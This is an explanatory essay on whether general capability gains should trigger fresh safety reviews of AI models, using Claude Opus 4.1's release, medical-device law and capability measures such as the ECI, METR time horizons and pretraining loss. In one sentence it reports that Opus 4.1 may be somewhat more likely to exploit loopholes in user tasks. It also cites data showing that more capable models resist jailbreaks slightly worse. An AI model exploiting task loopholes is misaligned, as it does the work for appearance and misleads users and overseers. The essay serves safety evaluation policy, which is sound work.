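# Whether general capability gains alone should count as risk-relevant changes to an AI model

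## What does it mean for a model change to be relevant to risk?

A general capability gain is an improvement, from one version of an AI model to the next, across many kinds of task, such as reasoning, coding and answering science questions. Developers release new versions every few weeks or months, and many differ from their predecessors mainly in this way. Before a major release, the leading developers test whether the model could help someone cause severe harm, or cause it while acting on its own. These tests require experts and time, and companies, regulators and researchers disagree about whether somewhat better scores on general tasks are enough reason to repeat them.

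Claude Opus 4.1, a model from the AI company Anthropic, shows how the question comes up in practice. It came out in August 2025 as an update to Claude Opus 4. Anthropic's *System Card Addendum* (2025), the safety document for the release, describes "incremental improvements" in reasoning, in following instructions and in overall performance. The company's policy at the time required comprehensive safety evaluations only when a model was "notably more capable" than the last one to undergo them. Either of two things could make it so: a gain on automated tests in risk-relevant fields worth at least a fourfold increase in effective compute (training computation adjusted for improvements in algorithms), or six months' worth of accumulated fine-tuning and other work to draw out the model's abilities. Opus 4.1 met neither condition, so the policy called for no new tests at all. Anthropic ran a set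 of automated ones anyway, with results that included these:

| Test | Opus 4 | Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Hard software engineering problems solved, out of 42 | 16.6 | 18.4 |
| Cybersecurity challenges solved, out of 35 | 16 | 18 |
| Novel biological engineering questions (score from 0 to 1) | 0.47 | 0.48 |
| Long virology task, first version | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| Long virology task, second version | 0.72 | 0.67 |
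| AI research task in reinforcement learning, best score | 0.625 | 0.425 |

Most of these differences are small, and on some tests the newer model did worse. The biological engineering score has an error margin of 0.09, nine times the size of the change. The software result is harder to dismiss, because Anthropic had set a threshold of 50 per cent on that test, or 21 problems, and a gain of fewer than two problems closed about two-fifths of the remaining gap. The company left out the expensive parts of its usual assessment: trials of how much the model helps human participants, expert attempts to draw out dangerous behaviour, and testing by government partners before release.

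### Versions, capabilities and reviews

A model version is one of several variants that share an origin. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code for complying with the EU's AI Act, treats variants that differ in fine-tuning, tools or safeguards as versions of the same model. A version can therefore become riskier without becoming more capable, for instance by gaining access to new software tools. The dispute over general capability concerns the simpler case in which the model itself has improved.

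Developers measure improvement mostly with benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks for comparing models by score. A general benchmark might cover graduate-level science or ordinary programming. A dangerous capability is a narrower skill that could directly enable severe harm, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or break into computer networks. General and dangerous capabilities overlap, since someone planning an attack also needs to read papers and fix code.

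AI can cause harm in different ways. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), guided by more than 100 independent experts, covers general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks. *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, a summary by the policy research institute IISD, lists the report's three categories of risk as malicious use, malfunctions (including loss of control), and effects on society such as disruption of the labour market. Arguments about reviewing new versions mostly concern misuse risk, where a person uses the model to do harm, and autonomy risk, where the model does harm through its own actions without anyone asking it to.

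A full review is all the work that precedes a major release. In the European Commission's code it has four steps. The developer identifies the risks, then analyses each one by testing the model and estimating how likely and severe the harm would be. It then decides whether the risks are acceptable. If they are not, it adds safeguards and starts again. After these steps, the developer reports to the regulator.

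The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes tests of varying strength in *Frontier Capability Assessments*. A relative assessment compares the new model with a reference model that the developer has already assessed. A bottleneck assessment checks whether the model has a specific skill that people need to cause harm but now lack. For example, if novices fail to make biological weapons because they lack laboratory technique, testers check whether the model can talk them through it. In a threat simulation, people attempt a safe stand-in for a large part of an attack, some with the model and some without, and the difference in their success is the model's uplift. Developers compare these results with capability thresholds, the levels of dangerous capability at which they have said stronger safeguards are needed.

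A risk-relevant change is a difference between versions that could alter the conclusion of the earlier safety assessment. This is narrower than "a change in risk", and whether a difference qualifies depends on how the developer argued for that conclusion. In an inability argument, the developer claims that the model is safe because it lacks the skill to cause the harm. A developer who cannot make that argument has to rely on safeguards, such as filters on dangerous requests. More skill is directly relevant to an inability argument, but it weakens a safeguards argument only if it helps someone get past the safeguards or makes the damage worse when they fail.

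### The comparison with medical devices

American medical device law already has a shortcut for products that resemble earlier ones. A high-risk new device must normally go through premarket approval, in which the manufacturer demonstrates independently that it is safe and effective. Most others can instead be compared with a "predicate", a similar device already legally on the market. According to the FDA's *The 510(k) Program* (2014), the new device is "substantially equivalent" if it has the same intended use and technological characteristics as the predicate. If the technology differs significantly, the manufacturer must show that the device is as safe and effective as one already on sale, and the difference must not raise different questions of safety and effectiveness. Shapiro's *Substantial Equivalence Premarket Review* reports that about 98 per cent of devices that need review before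 sale take this route, and defends it as the right approach for most devices.

The approach is appealing for AI because a developer knows its previous model well, has already gathered evidence about it, and can often show that the new version behaves in much the same way. Proposals to regulate frontier AI through FDA-style approval, such as *Certified Safe* (2024), would make such a shortcut more valuable, because every version that failed to qualify would have to go through the whole process. The European Commission's code has a similar shortcut. A model can count as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model if, among other conditions, it scores no higher on light benchmarks of general and risk-specific capabilities, and developers may disregard minor increases that do not materially raise the risk.

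That condition would look odd in device law, where nobody would refuse to call a new glucose meter equivalent because it was more accurate. A device has a stated use, and doing better at that use is normally good for the patient. A general-purpose model isn't limited in this way. If it gets better at planning experiments, it gets better at planning them for anyone who asks, so the same score may show both that it is at least as effective as its predecessor and that it is less safe.

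Device law is stricter about improvements than this contrast suggests. The FDA's *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Change* (2017) tells manufacturers that a change intended to significantly improve safety or effectiveness probably needs a new submission, because the effect that triggers review "could be positive or negative". So the analogy supports relying on earlier evidence when two products are alike, but not exempting a new version from review because it is better.

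### Three questions in one

Someone who asks whether a capability gain "counts" as risk-relevant may be asking whether it changes risk at all, whether it warrants a quick check, or whether it warrants a full review. People who disagree about whether it counts are often answering different questions.

Almost any real capability gain changes risk a little. A model that writes better code saves time for criminals who need code and for the people defending against them, so it can be unclear whether the net risk rises or falls. Knowing that the risk has changed is very little help in deciding what to do, because the change may be far too small to alter the earlier conclusion about the model's risk.

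A screening test needs much less justification than a full review because it takes less work. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a screening test takes a hundredth of the work and catches half as many of the dangerous versions. It is then worth running when the chance of danger is fifty times lower. A developer can run one without believing that the risk has changed, since the test is meant to find that out. Under the European Commission's code, developers run "lighter-touch" evaluations at set trigger points, and the results can lead to a full assessment. Anthropic's policy required neither kind of testing for Opus 4.1, but the company ran the automated tests anyway, which suggests that it saw some value in checking even where it saw no need for a review.

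### Four positions

The strictest position is that every gain counts as relevant to risk. It assumes that general skill helps with nearly every task, including harmful ones, and that nobody can reliably tell in advance which gain will matter. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) partly supports this position. It criticizes a developer's promise to reassess a model that shows "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance", because by the time anyone notices a jump, it may be larger than the safeguards can handle. This objection supports reviews that do not wait for a visible gain, and a frequent fixed schedule would meet that need as well as reviewing every version.

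Opponents reply that small gains do not count by themselves. They point out that severe harm usually depends on things a slightly better model does not supply, such as restricted materials or a specialised facility, and that small differences in score are partly noise. They can also appeal to the safety margin in the earlier assessment. Under the European Commission's code, developers should leave a margin that takes account of, among other things, "capability improvements after the time of assessment". If the last assessment left that margin, it was meant to cover small gains, but relying on it requires knowing how much of it is left.

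On a more targeted view, a general gain counts only if it increases a dangerous capability or brings the model near a threshold. The Frontier Model Forum reasons similarly that a modest gain far from a threshold may be acceptable without deeper testing, because even a large measurement error would not put the model close to it. Near a threshold, a small benchmark gain could be meaningful progress towards it. On this view, the two extra software problems that Opus 4.1 solved matter more at 18 out of 42 than they would have at 5. This view assumes that tests can establish with some accuracy where the threshold is and how close the model is to it, and the Forum concedes that benchmarks often connect only indirectly to real-world risk.

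The remaining position is that gains count once they accumulate. If ten successive versions each improve by two points, the tenth is twenty points above the last model that had a full review, even though each version is only two points above the one before it. Developers can catch this by comparing each new version with the last fully reviewed model. The six-month condition in Anthropic's policy is one attempt to catch this kind of drift, and the FDA similarly has manufacturers compare a modified device with the version the agency last cleared.

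These positions are partly compatible. Someone can hold that a small gain is not risk-relevant by itself unless the model is near a threshold, and that many small gains together are. They cannot also hold that every gain is risk-relevant by itself, a claim that depends mainly on how closely general scores track dangerous capabilities. A general gain is evidence about danger if the two are closely correlated, but if the correlation is weak, neither a gain nor the lack of one is strong evidence.

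### Two ways for a rule to go wrong

A rule for deciding which model versions to review can miss a dangerous version or send a harmless one through a full review. Medical device regulators have long worried about the same two errors. *Premarket Notification Review Program*, a 1986 FDA memorandum, warned that judging equivalence too narrowly would delay devices that benefit the public, while judging it too broadly would let devices with new or different risks onto the market.

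Lowering the threshold for review means missing fewer dangerous versions of a model but needlessly reviewing more harmless ones. Only a test that better separates the two can reduce both errors, and a badly chosen rule can increase both. Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) made this last point about the models that analysts use to estimate AI risk. They said that updating these models purely on a fixed schedule can leave them outdated when things change fast and waste effort when nothing has changed. They generally preferred triggers such as the release of a significantly more capable AI model, but did not agree on how often to update.

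The Frontier Model Forum notes that developers may lean towards testing too much, because missing a harmful capability has worse consequences than running extra tests. That seems right for a single quick test, but it is less obvious for full reviews of every version, since a review can delay improvements in safety as well as skill. In Anthropic's automated tests, Opus 4.1 responded harmlessly to 98.76 per cent of requests that broke the company's rules, compared with 97.27 per cent for Opus 4, and in simulated conversations it cooperated with egregious misuse about 25 per cent less often. A long delay would have kept Opus 4 in use, even though it complied with more harmful requests. Based on the same tests, Anthropic also thought that Opus 4.1 might be somewhat more likely to exploit loopholes in the tasks users set it.

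## How can the size of a general capability gain be measured?

Terms like the European Commission's "minor" and Anthropic's "notably more capable" mean little without a scale. Several scales exist, and the same update can look trivial on one and large on another. The update from Claude Opus 4 to Opus 4.1 is a useful test case because figures are available on more than one scale.

The most direct measure is a benchmark score. On Anthropic's software engineering test, the score rose from 16.6 to 18.4 problems out of 42. Depending on the calculation, that is a rise of 4 percentage points, an 11 per cent increase in problems solved, or a 7 per cent fall in failures. Scores also depend on the wording of the prompts, the software around the model and how much computation it may use while answering, so a change in set-up can be mistaken for a gain in capability. A single benchmark also covers only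 one kind of task.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks into one score. It comes from the research group Epoch AI and uses a method that Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) set out in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They give each model a capability, C, and each benchmark a difficulty, D, and a slope, α. The model's predicted score on the benchmark is then

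score = σ(α × (C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

The function σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. If a model's capability equals the benchmark's difficulty, the input is 0 and the predicted score is 50 per cent. The slope sets how fast the score climbs as capability increases, and it is shallower when the benchmark's tasks vary more in difficulty.

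Nobody can observe C, D or α directly, so Ho and colleagues estimated them from benchmark scores. They collected 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, leaving out any model with scores on three benchmarks or fewer. They then used a standard fitting procedure to find the capabilities, difficulties and slopes whose predicted scores came closest to the actual ones. Two models with no benchmarks in common can still be compared if both share benchmarks with other models.

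The fit does not determine the scale's zero point or unit. Adding the same number to every capability and difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged, and so does doubling them all while halving the slopes. Ho and colleagues therefore fixed the scale by convention, giving WinoGrande, an older test of common-sense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On that scale, GPT-5 scored 2.65 and the first Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 1.81. Epoch's public index rescales these values so that the two models score 150 and 130, which makes one original unit worth about 24 index points. Because the zero is arbitrary, it makes no sense to say that GPT-5 is 15 per cent more capable than Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

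Suppose a new version adds 0.2 to the number going into σ (the "logit"). If the reference model scored 50 per cent on a benchmark, its logit was 0, the new version's is 0.2, and the predicted score rises to about 55 per cent. If the reference model scored 90 per cent, the logit rises from 2.2 to 2.4, and the predicted score rises only to about 91.7 per cent. From 99 per cent, it would rise to 99.2. In every case the odds of success increase by 22 per cent. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, this shift corresponds to roughly five index points. When Ho and colleagues wrote, the best models were improving by about 0.55 of the original units a year, so 0.2 was about four months of progress.

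### Why saturated benchmarks hide gains

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so near the maximum that its scores no longer distinguish them. In the worked example, an improvement that adds 5 points to a score in the middle of the range adds a fifth of a point near the top. Random error also shrinks near the top, but more slowly than the gain, so a test needs more questions to detect the same small improvement with the same confidence. It needs nearly three times as many when models score 90 per cent as when they score 50 per cent, and about 25 times as many when they score 99 per cent.

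Errors in a test's marking key lower the score at which progress seems to end. If 3 per cent of the answers in the key are wrong, a model that answers every question correctly scores only about 97 per cent.

OpenAI's models o1 and o3 are 0.23 units apart in the fit by Ho and colleagues, which is about five months of progress at the frontier. The formula predicts scores of 90.7 and 92.5 per cent for them on WinoGrande, so a developer who compared them on that test alone could report a minor increase. On a benchmark with the same slope where o1 scored 50 per cent, the predicted gap would be nearly 6 points. A rule that exempts small score increases therefore also needs to restrict which tests can be used, for example by requiring that the reference model score near the middle of their range.

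Very hard benchmarks have the opposite problem, because a model can improve a great deal and still score zero. GPT and GPT-2, for example, would both have scored zero on FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics. The index handles both problems by relying on other benchmarks to compare the models, but it needs enough benchmarks of the right difficulty. Ho and colleagues suspect that their method overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because so few models had done well on them.

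### How precise the index is

Each ECI score comes with an error interval. These are some of the scores and intervals for successive versions of leading models in Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, which covers models up to December 2025:

| Model | ECI | Error interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 143.1 | 139.8–145.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 143.8 | 140.5–146.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, March version | 144.0 | 141.1–146.3 |
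| Gemini 2.5 Pro, May version | 142.5 | 137.7–145.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, June version | 146.2 | 143.7–149.4 |
| GPT-5.1 | 150.3 | 148.8–152.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 152.0 | 149.0–157.0 |

The gain from Opus 4 to Opus 4.1 is 0.8 points, but each model's interval is between 5 and 6 points wide, so the index alone can't show that Opus 4.1 is better. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro seems to get worse in May and then jump by 3.6 points in June, but even the May and June intervals overlap. The uncertainty is much larger for models with fewer results, such as Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, whose interval spans 13 points, and the original GPT-4, whose interval spans 18. Epoch estimates that the frontier has advanced about 15 points a year since April 2024, so an interval 6 points wide equals nearly five months of progress.

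Two models can differ in capability even when the intervals around their scores overlap. Each interval describes one model's score, and some of the error is common to both. If the index's estimate of a benchmark's difficulty is wrong, it is wrong for every model that took that benchmark. When two versions have taken the same tests, the difference between them may therefore be clearer than their separate intervals suggest, so a reviewer needs an interval for the difference itself.

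The index also assumes that a single number can describe a model's capability, which Ho and colleagues say is not true. They make the assumption because it keeps the method simple and predicts scores fairly well. On benchmarks with more than 40 results, the formula accounts for about 81 per cent of the variation in scores on average. The errors follow a pattern, with Claude models tending to do better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, and worse on GeoBench, which uses images. A version that improved a lot at coding and nowhere else would therefore move the index only a little.

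How much a capability index moves depends on which benchmarks it includes. Splitting one benchmark into two similar halves roughly doubles its weight, even though the questions are the same. Anthropic's own index does not always agree with Epoch's. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* suggests, as a best guess, that Anthropic's contains more coding and more agentic tasks, in which a model works through many steps by itself, while mathematics influences Epoch's more at the top end. If so, Anthropic's index is probably more useful to a reviewer worried about autonomy risk.

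### Effective compute

Anthropic's policy measured capability gains by the increase in effective compute, meaning how much more computation the old training method would have needed to produce a model as good as the new one. If a developer doubles the computation and finds a training method that is three times as efficient, effective compute rises sixfold. This approach still requires a separate measure of capability to determine when two models are equally good.

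Ho and colleagues model capability on their own scale as C = k × ln(F) + b, where F is the amount of training computation, k is how much capability rises when ln(F) increases by one, and b represents the quality of the training method. They estimate k at about 0.168 from three families of Meta's Llama models, each trained with one method at several sizes. Among frontier models, b rose by about 0.3 a year. These figures imply that the computation needed to reach a given capability fell about sixfold each year, but the uncertainty is huge, with estimates ranging from no improvement to fiftyfold.

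The same equation can roughly convert Anthropic's fourfold condition into points on the ECI. Multiplying computation by four adds 0.168 × ln(4), or 0.23 units, which is between 5 and 6 points. The lowest and highest estimates of k give about 4 points and nearly 7. The conversion is only indicative because Anthropic applied the condition to tests in risk-relevant fields. A gain of this size is about the width of one model's error interval, so the index could hardly detect the smaller gains that a much stricter condition would have covered.

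A developer can also undercount effective compute by overlooking part of what made training more efficient. For *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with every combination of methods and public datasets from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient over the period, while better model design and training methods made it 3.7 times as efficient. Their models were much smaller than commercial ones, so the split may differ at the frontier. But a developer who counted improvements in hardware and algorithms and left out better data could miss most of a real gain.

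### The length of task a model can complete

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures capability in a more intuitive unit, human working time. It times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks, then estimates the model's time horizon, which is the task length at which the model's chance of success drops to a given level, usually 50 per cent.

Epoch's data include METR's results for both Claude models. Opus 4 had a time horizon of 86 minutes (interval 45 to 147), and Opus 4.1 had one of 114 minutes (interval 58 to 209), a third longer. The average score on METR's tasks rose from 0.64 to 0.67. Both time horizon estimates lie within the range that the two intervals share, so the improvement could again be noise. Still, a company that wanted to call the update minor would cite its 0.8-point gain on the ECI, and a critic would point to the one-third increase in time horizon.

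The two measures diverge in this way because the time horizon is roughly an exponential function of the capability score. Comparing models that had both kinds of score, Ho and colleagues found that the time horizon in minutes is about e^(3.69C − 4.58), where C is capability on their scale, and that C explains 85 per cent of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. An increase of 0.2 in C, as in the worked example, can therefore move one benchmark only from 90 to 91.7 per cent while corresponding to a doubling in the length of task a model can finish.

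Time horizons saturate too. When the longest measured horizon was about 12 hours, *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* noted that this was close to the most METR could measure, since longer tasks are increasingly expensive to build and check. For Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, the confidence interval already ran from under 2 hours to more than 20.

### Pretraining loss

Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Pretraining loss measures how badly the model does this. At each point in a test text, the model assigns a probability to the piece of text that actually comes next, and the loss is the average negative logarithm of those probabilities. A perfect predictor would have a loss of zero. Researchers also call this loss log-perplexity. It requires no exam questions and does not saturate as benchmarks do, which makes it attractive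 for tracking progress over many years.

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's own losses in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) and argued that developers across the industry should use loss to compare models and to inform shared safety standards, including limits on progress. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics.

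METR's analysis of these data, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), attracted the most attention. It fitted two straight lines to the losses of OpenAI's models. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year up to February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

The earlier, flat stretch is the clearest reason to doubt that capability has been growing seven times as fast. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that the chart shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart. The two models are 26 points apart on the ECI, but anyone who had judged GPT-5.2 by its loss would have taken it for a minor update to GPT-4.

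One possible explanation for the sudden fall, given by the forum user gw in *gw's Shortform* (2026), is that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied the accumulated research all at once. This fits the dates and would mean that the jump was partly catching up. The measurement is also open to question, because OpenAI used a small set of text from its own code, and recent models train on more code than older ones did. Models also split text into pieces differently, which can change the average without any change in skill.

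Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports another hypothesis from METR. The loss may break its trend while the ECI does not because models differ in how much they benefit from writing longer answers. Loss would not reflect that difference, because it measures prediction one piece of text at a time.

Anthropic replied on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published the company's own loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. But Kaplan stressed that it does not depend on the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, in which models learn to solve problems and write code by receiving rewards for good results. In one of the reply's examples, which Lorica (2026) picks out in *The Case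 Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss and capability scores of 127 and 149. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) gives the figures for these and two other OpenAI models, with capability measured on Anthropic's index:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

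The last two rows are the strongest evidence against using loss to measure capability, because GPT-4.5 has a clearly lower loss than o3 but scores 12 points lower on capability. Ranking two models by loss can therefore put them in the wrong order. The two measures also diverge for Anthropic's models. According to oaoage, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly equal losses but scored 130, 133 and 140.

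A broader comparison supports the conclusion drawn from these hand-picked cases. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, studied 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. At a fixed loss, their ECI scores rose by 6.9 points a year (95 per cent interval 4.8 to 9.0), about half the rate at which the best such models improved overall. The result changed little whether Ivanov measured loss on web text, code or other material, which weakens the objection that OpenAI's use of code distorted its chart. It is uncertain whether the result holds for closed models.

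This problem especially affects reviews of new versions, because an update that consists only of more reinforcement learning leaves the underlying model's loss unchanged, however much the finished model improves. An unchanged loss therefore doesn't justify skipping the check, although a fall in loss is a good reason to look more closely at a new model.

### What is left of "minor"

A philosophical objection to all these scales is that none has equal units. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, compares them with temperature, where going from 10 to 11 degrees Celsius is the same amount of warming as going from 30 to 31. Calling a model's gain large or small requires a capability scale with the same property, and Lewis argues that none exists.

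A test score has to track the trait behind it, and that trait has to track what people care about. If one pupil gets 6 out of 10 in a maths test and another gets 4, the first is probably better at maths, but not 50 per cent better. Scores preserve rank order reasonably well across both links, but they preserve the size of differences only if both links are extremely tight. Both links are that tight in a sprint, because someone who takes twice as long to run 100 metres is half as fast. Lewis thinks general capability is more like footballing ability, which has no such measure.

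The ECI's formula assigns distances, but Lewis replies that these come from the choice of curve. The logistic function treats the step from 50 to 55 per cent and the step from 90 to 91.7 per cent as equal. Among other S-shaped curves, one based on the normal distribution makes the second step about a fifth smaller than the first, and a common lopsided curve (the complementary log-log) makes it only about half as large. Lewis says that other curves can fit benchmark data just as well, so the data do not show which is right.

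Lewis considers this a fairly small problem for the broad picture, since ECI scores correlate at about 0.97 with a simple ranking of the models. The bigger worry is that people design new benchmarks to distinguish between the models available at the time. If each new generation of tests covered a narrower range of ability, slowing progress could still look steady. Correcting the index for this requires assuming that every benchmark follows a curve of the same basic shape.

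Expressing gains as time does not solve the problem. The forum post *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) converts gaps of 1.6 to 1.7 points on Anthropic's index into three weeks of progress, at a rate of 29 points a year. At 15 points a year, the same gaps would be nearly six weeks. If "minor" meant less than a month of progress, it would cover larger gains as progress sped up, which seems backwards for a safety rule.

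Lewis's argument rules out some uses of "minor" but not others. A rule can't treat a gain of, say, 3 points as equally unimportant everywhere on the scale. The step from 140 to 143 might change nothing of practical importance, while the step from 160 to 163 might let a model finish an attack it could previously only partly carry out. Lewis raises the possibility that capability is a "jagged staircase" of this kind. The same reasoning rules out claims that one update was half as big as another.

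A rule that needs only the order of scores works much better. A developer can check that a new version scores no higher than the reference model, or that it is still below the level that calls for a full review, without measuring the distance between scores. An exam's pass mark is similarly useful even though nobody thinks that the marks measure equal amounts of knowledge. The examiner has to look at what candidates near the pass mark can do, and a developer would likewise have to establish what models near the chosen level can do. A developer who relies on a model being "far" below that level, however, needs a measure of distance.

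More modestly, "minor" can mean that the gain is too small for the tests to distinguish from zero. This is a claim about measurement, so it doesn't require equal units. But it can be true simply because the tests are poor, and a developer with only 20 questions could call almost any gain minor on this basis. The claim is useful only if the developer also states how large a gain the tests would have detected, and uses tests on which the reference model has plenty of room to improve.

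## Do general benchmark scores rise together with dangerous capabilities?

Across large groups of models, those with higher general scores tend to answer questions about pathogens and toxic chemicals more accurately and to be better at breaking into computers. But a reviewer has to compare a new version of a model with the previous one, and general scores are a much weaker guide to differences in dangerous capabilities between the two.

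### Correlations across many models

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, suspected that many popular safety tests mostly measured general capability, which would let a developer present an ordinary improvement as progress on safety. To check, they collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 general benchmarks, covering subjects such as school mathematics, medicine and common-sense reasoning. They rescaled each benchmark so that its scores had the same average and spread, and gave each model a single capability score:

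capability score = w₁ × (score on benchmark 1) + … + w₁₂ × (score on benchmark 12)

The weights, w, came from principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of scores on which the models differ most. This sum accounted for 70.8 per cent of the variation in the chat models' scores and 78.3 per cent in a separate group of 27 base models, which had not yet been trained to act as assistants.

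The team then ranked the chat models by capability score and by each safety test, and calculated how well the two rankings agreed. A rank correlation of 1 means that the rankings are identical, 0 that they are unrelated, and −1 that one is the reverse of the other. In these results, a positive number means that more capable models had more of the property:

| Property tested | Rank correlation with general capability |
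|---|---|
| Hazardous knowledge, biology | 0.88 |
| Hazardous knowledge, cybersecurity | 0.86 |
| Hazardous knowledge, chemistry | 0.81 |
| Knowledge of everyday ethical norms | 0.82 |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| Telling users what they want to hear | 0.67 |
| Resisting jailbreaks (three kinds of attack) | −0.28 to −0.43 |

The hazardous knowledge scores come from the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a multiple-choice test of knowledge useful for building weapons or attacking computers. These scores track general capability about as closely as an ordinary benchmark would. Pairs of general benchmarks from the set correlated at 0.675 on average, which is naturally lower than a benchmark's correlation with the combined capability score, because combining 12 benchmarks cancels out some of the noise in each. The amount of computation used in training predicted hazardous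 biology knowledge as well as general capability did, with a correlation of 0.91.

The square of a rank correlation is the share of the variation in one ranking that the other explains. General capability therefore leaves about 23 per cent of the variation in the biology ranking unexplained, 26 per cent in cybersecurity and 34 per cent in chemistry.

The last row of the table shows that more capable models were, if anything, slightly worse at resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's refusals. The correlations are weak, but they provide no evidence that safeguards improve automatically as models become more capable. This matters to any developer whose safety case relies on safeguards.

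WMDP measures knowledge rather than practical skill. The best evidence on practical skill comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that has tested more than 30 advanced systems. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that models completed just over 10 per cent of apprentice-level cyber tasks in early 2024 and later reached 50 per cent. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimates models' time horizons on cyber tasks at an 80 per cent success rate. In February 2026, the institute calculated that these horizons had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. A similar calculation for METR's software tasks gave a doubling time of 4.2 months, so models had been improving at hacking and ordinary programming at almost the same pace. METR's time horizons also rise closely with the ECI, so the ability to work alone for a long time tracks general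 capability too.

Trends like these are weaker evidence of a link between general and dangerous capabilities than they seem. AI models have improved at nearly everything since 2023, and any two skills that improve over the same years will be correlated, even if progress in one doesn't contribute to the other.

### One ability or many?

More recent studies of benchmark scores find the same general factor, but it leaves more of the variation unexplained. Epoch AI compared 17 benchmarks in pairs and found a median rank correlation of 0.73. The correlation was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 for those in different categories. This small difference suggests that a gain in one field usually comes with gains in others. Individual benchmarks' correlations with Epoch's overall index, the ECI, ranged from 0.46 to 0.96, so the index was a poor guide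 to at least one kind of task.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports a principal component analysis of benchmarks from 2023 onwards. The first component captured about half of the variation, compared with the 70.8 per cent that Ren and colleagues found with older and easier tests. Only one other component was distinguishable from what random data would produce, and only barely. Models that scored high on it were good at working through computer tasks and bad at vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest scorers were all Claude models, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI.

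Epoch gives two possible explanations for the large first component. In a "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, and improving it raises performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate and rise together only because customers want all of them and developers work on each one. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds. Psychologists have faced a similar ambiguity. Krakauer (2026) points out in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* that they use "general intelligence" to describe correlations between abilities, and that a long list of abilities isn't enough to establish it.

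The difference affects what to review. In a deep world, a general gain would be a warning about every dangerous capability, including those nobody has thought to test. In a contingent world, it would be a warning mainly about fields close to those the developer had worked on, and a developer could hold back a dangerous skill by not training it. Epoch takes the Claude pattern as slight evidence for the contingent view, because Anthropic concentrated on coding and its models did not become exceptional at mathematics.

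A low general score does not show that a model lacks dangerous capabilities. Epoch AI warns that highly specialised models can score low on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and still be very capable in their own field.

### Why neighbouring versions are harder to compare

The models in Ren and colleagues' study ranged from half a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to roughly 280 times that many. Almost any two tests will rank models similarly across a range that wide. Epoch gives the same warning about its own correlations. METR's results also cover a wide range, from GPT-2 XL, released in 2019, to Claude Opus 4.5. Benchmarks can rank models differently when all the models are recent.

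The larger the gap in general capability between two models, the more likely it is that the more capable one is also the better hacker. Suppose that a model's cyber skill depends partly on its general capability and partly on something particular to that model, that both parts follow a bell curve, and that general capability and cyber skill correlate at 0.86. If two models differ in general capability by two standard deviations (a standard deviation is roughly the typical distance from the average), the more capable one will be the better hacker 99 per cent of the time. If they differ by a tenth of a standard deviation, that falls to 55 per cent. A tenth of a standard deviation is slightly less than the gap between Llama-3 8B and Mistral 7B, two models of similar size in Ren and colleagues' study.

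Successive versions of a model from one developer should be easier to predict, because they share data and training methods. If the part of cyber skill that general capability does not explain correlates at 0.9 between versions, the 55 per cent rises to about 65 per cent. Even then, a reviewer who saw a small general gain would be unsure whether cyber skill had gone up or down.

Anthropic's tests of AI research skill, which it uses to judge autonomy risk, show the same thing in practice. These are the results for three successive flagship models in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview:

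| Task | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speeding up low-level code (times faster) | 252 | 190 | 399 |
| Forecasting (error, lower is better) | 5.71 | 5.80 | 4.55 |
| Speeding up the training of a language model (times faster) | 16.5 | 34 | 51.9 |
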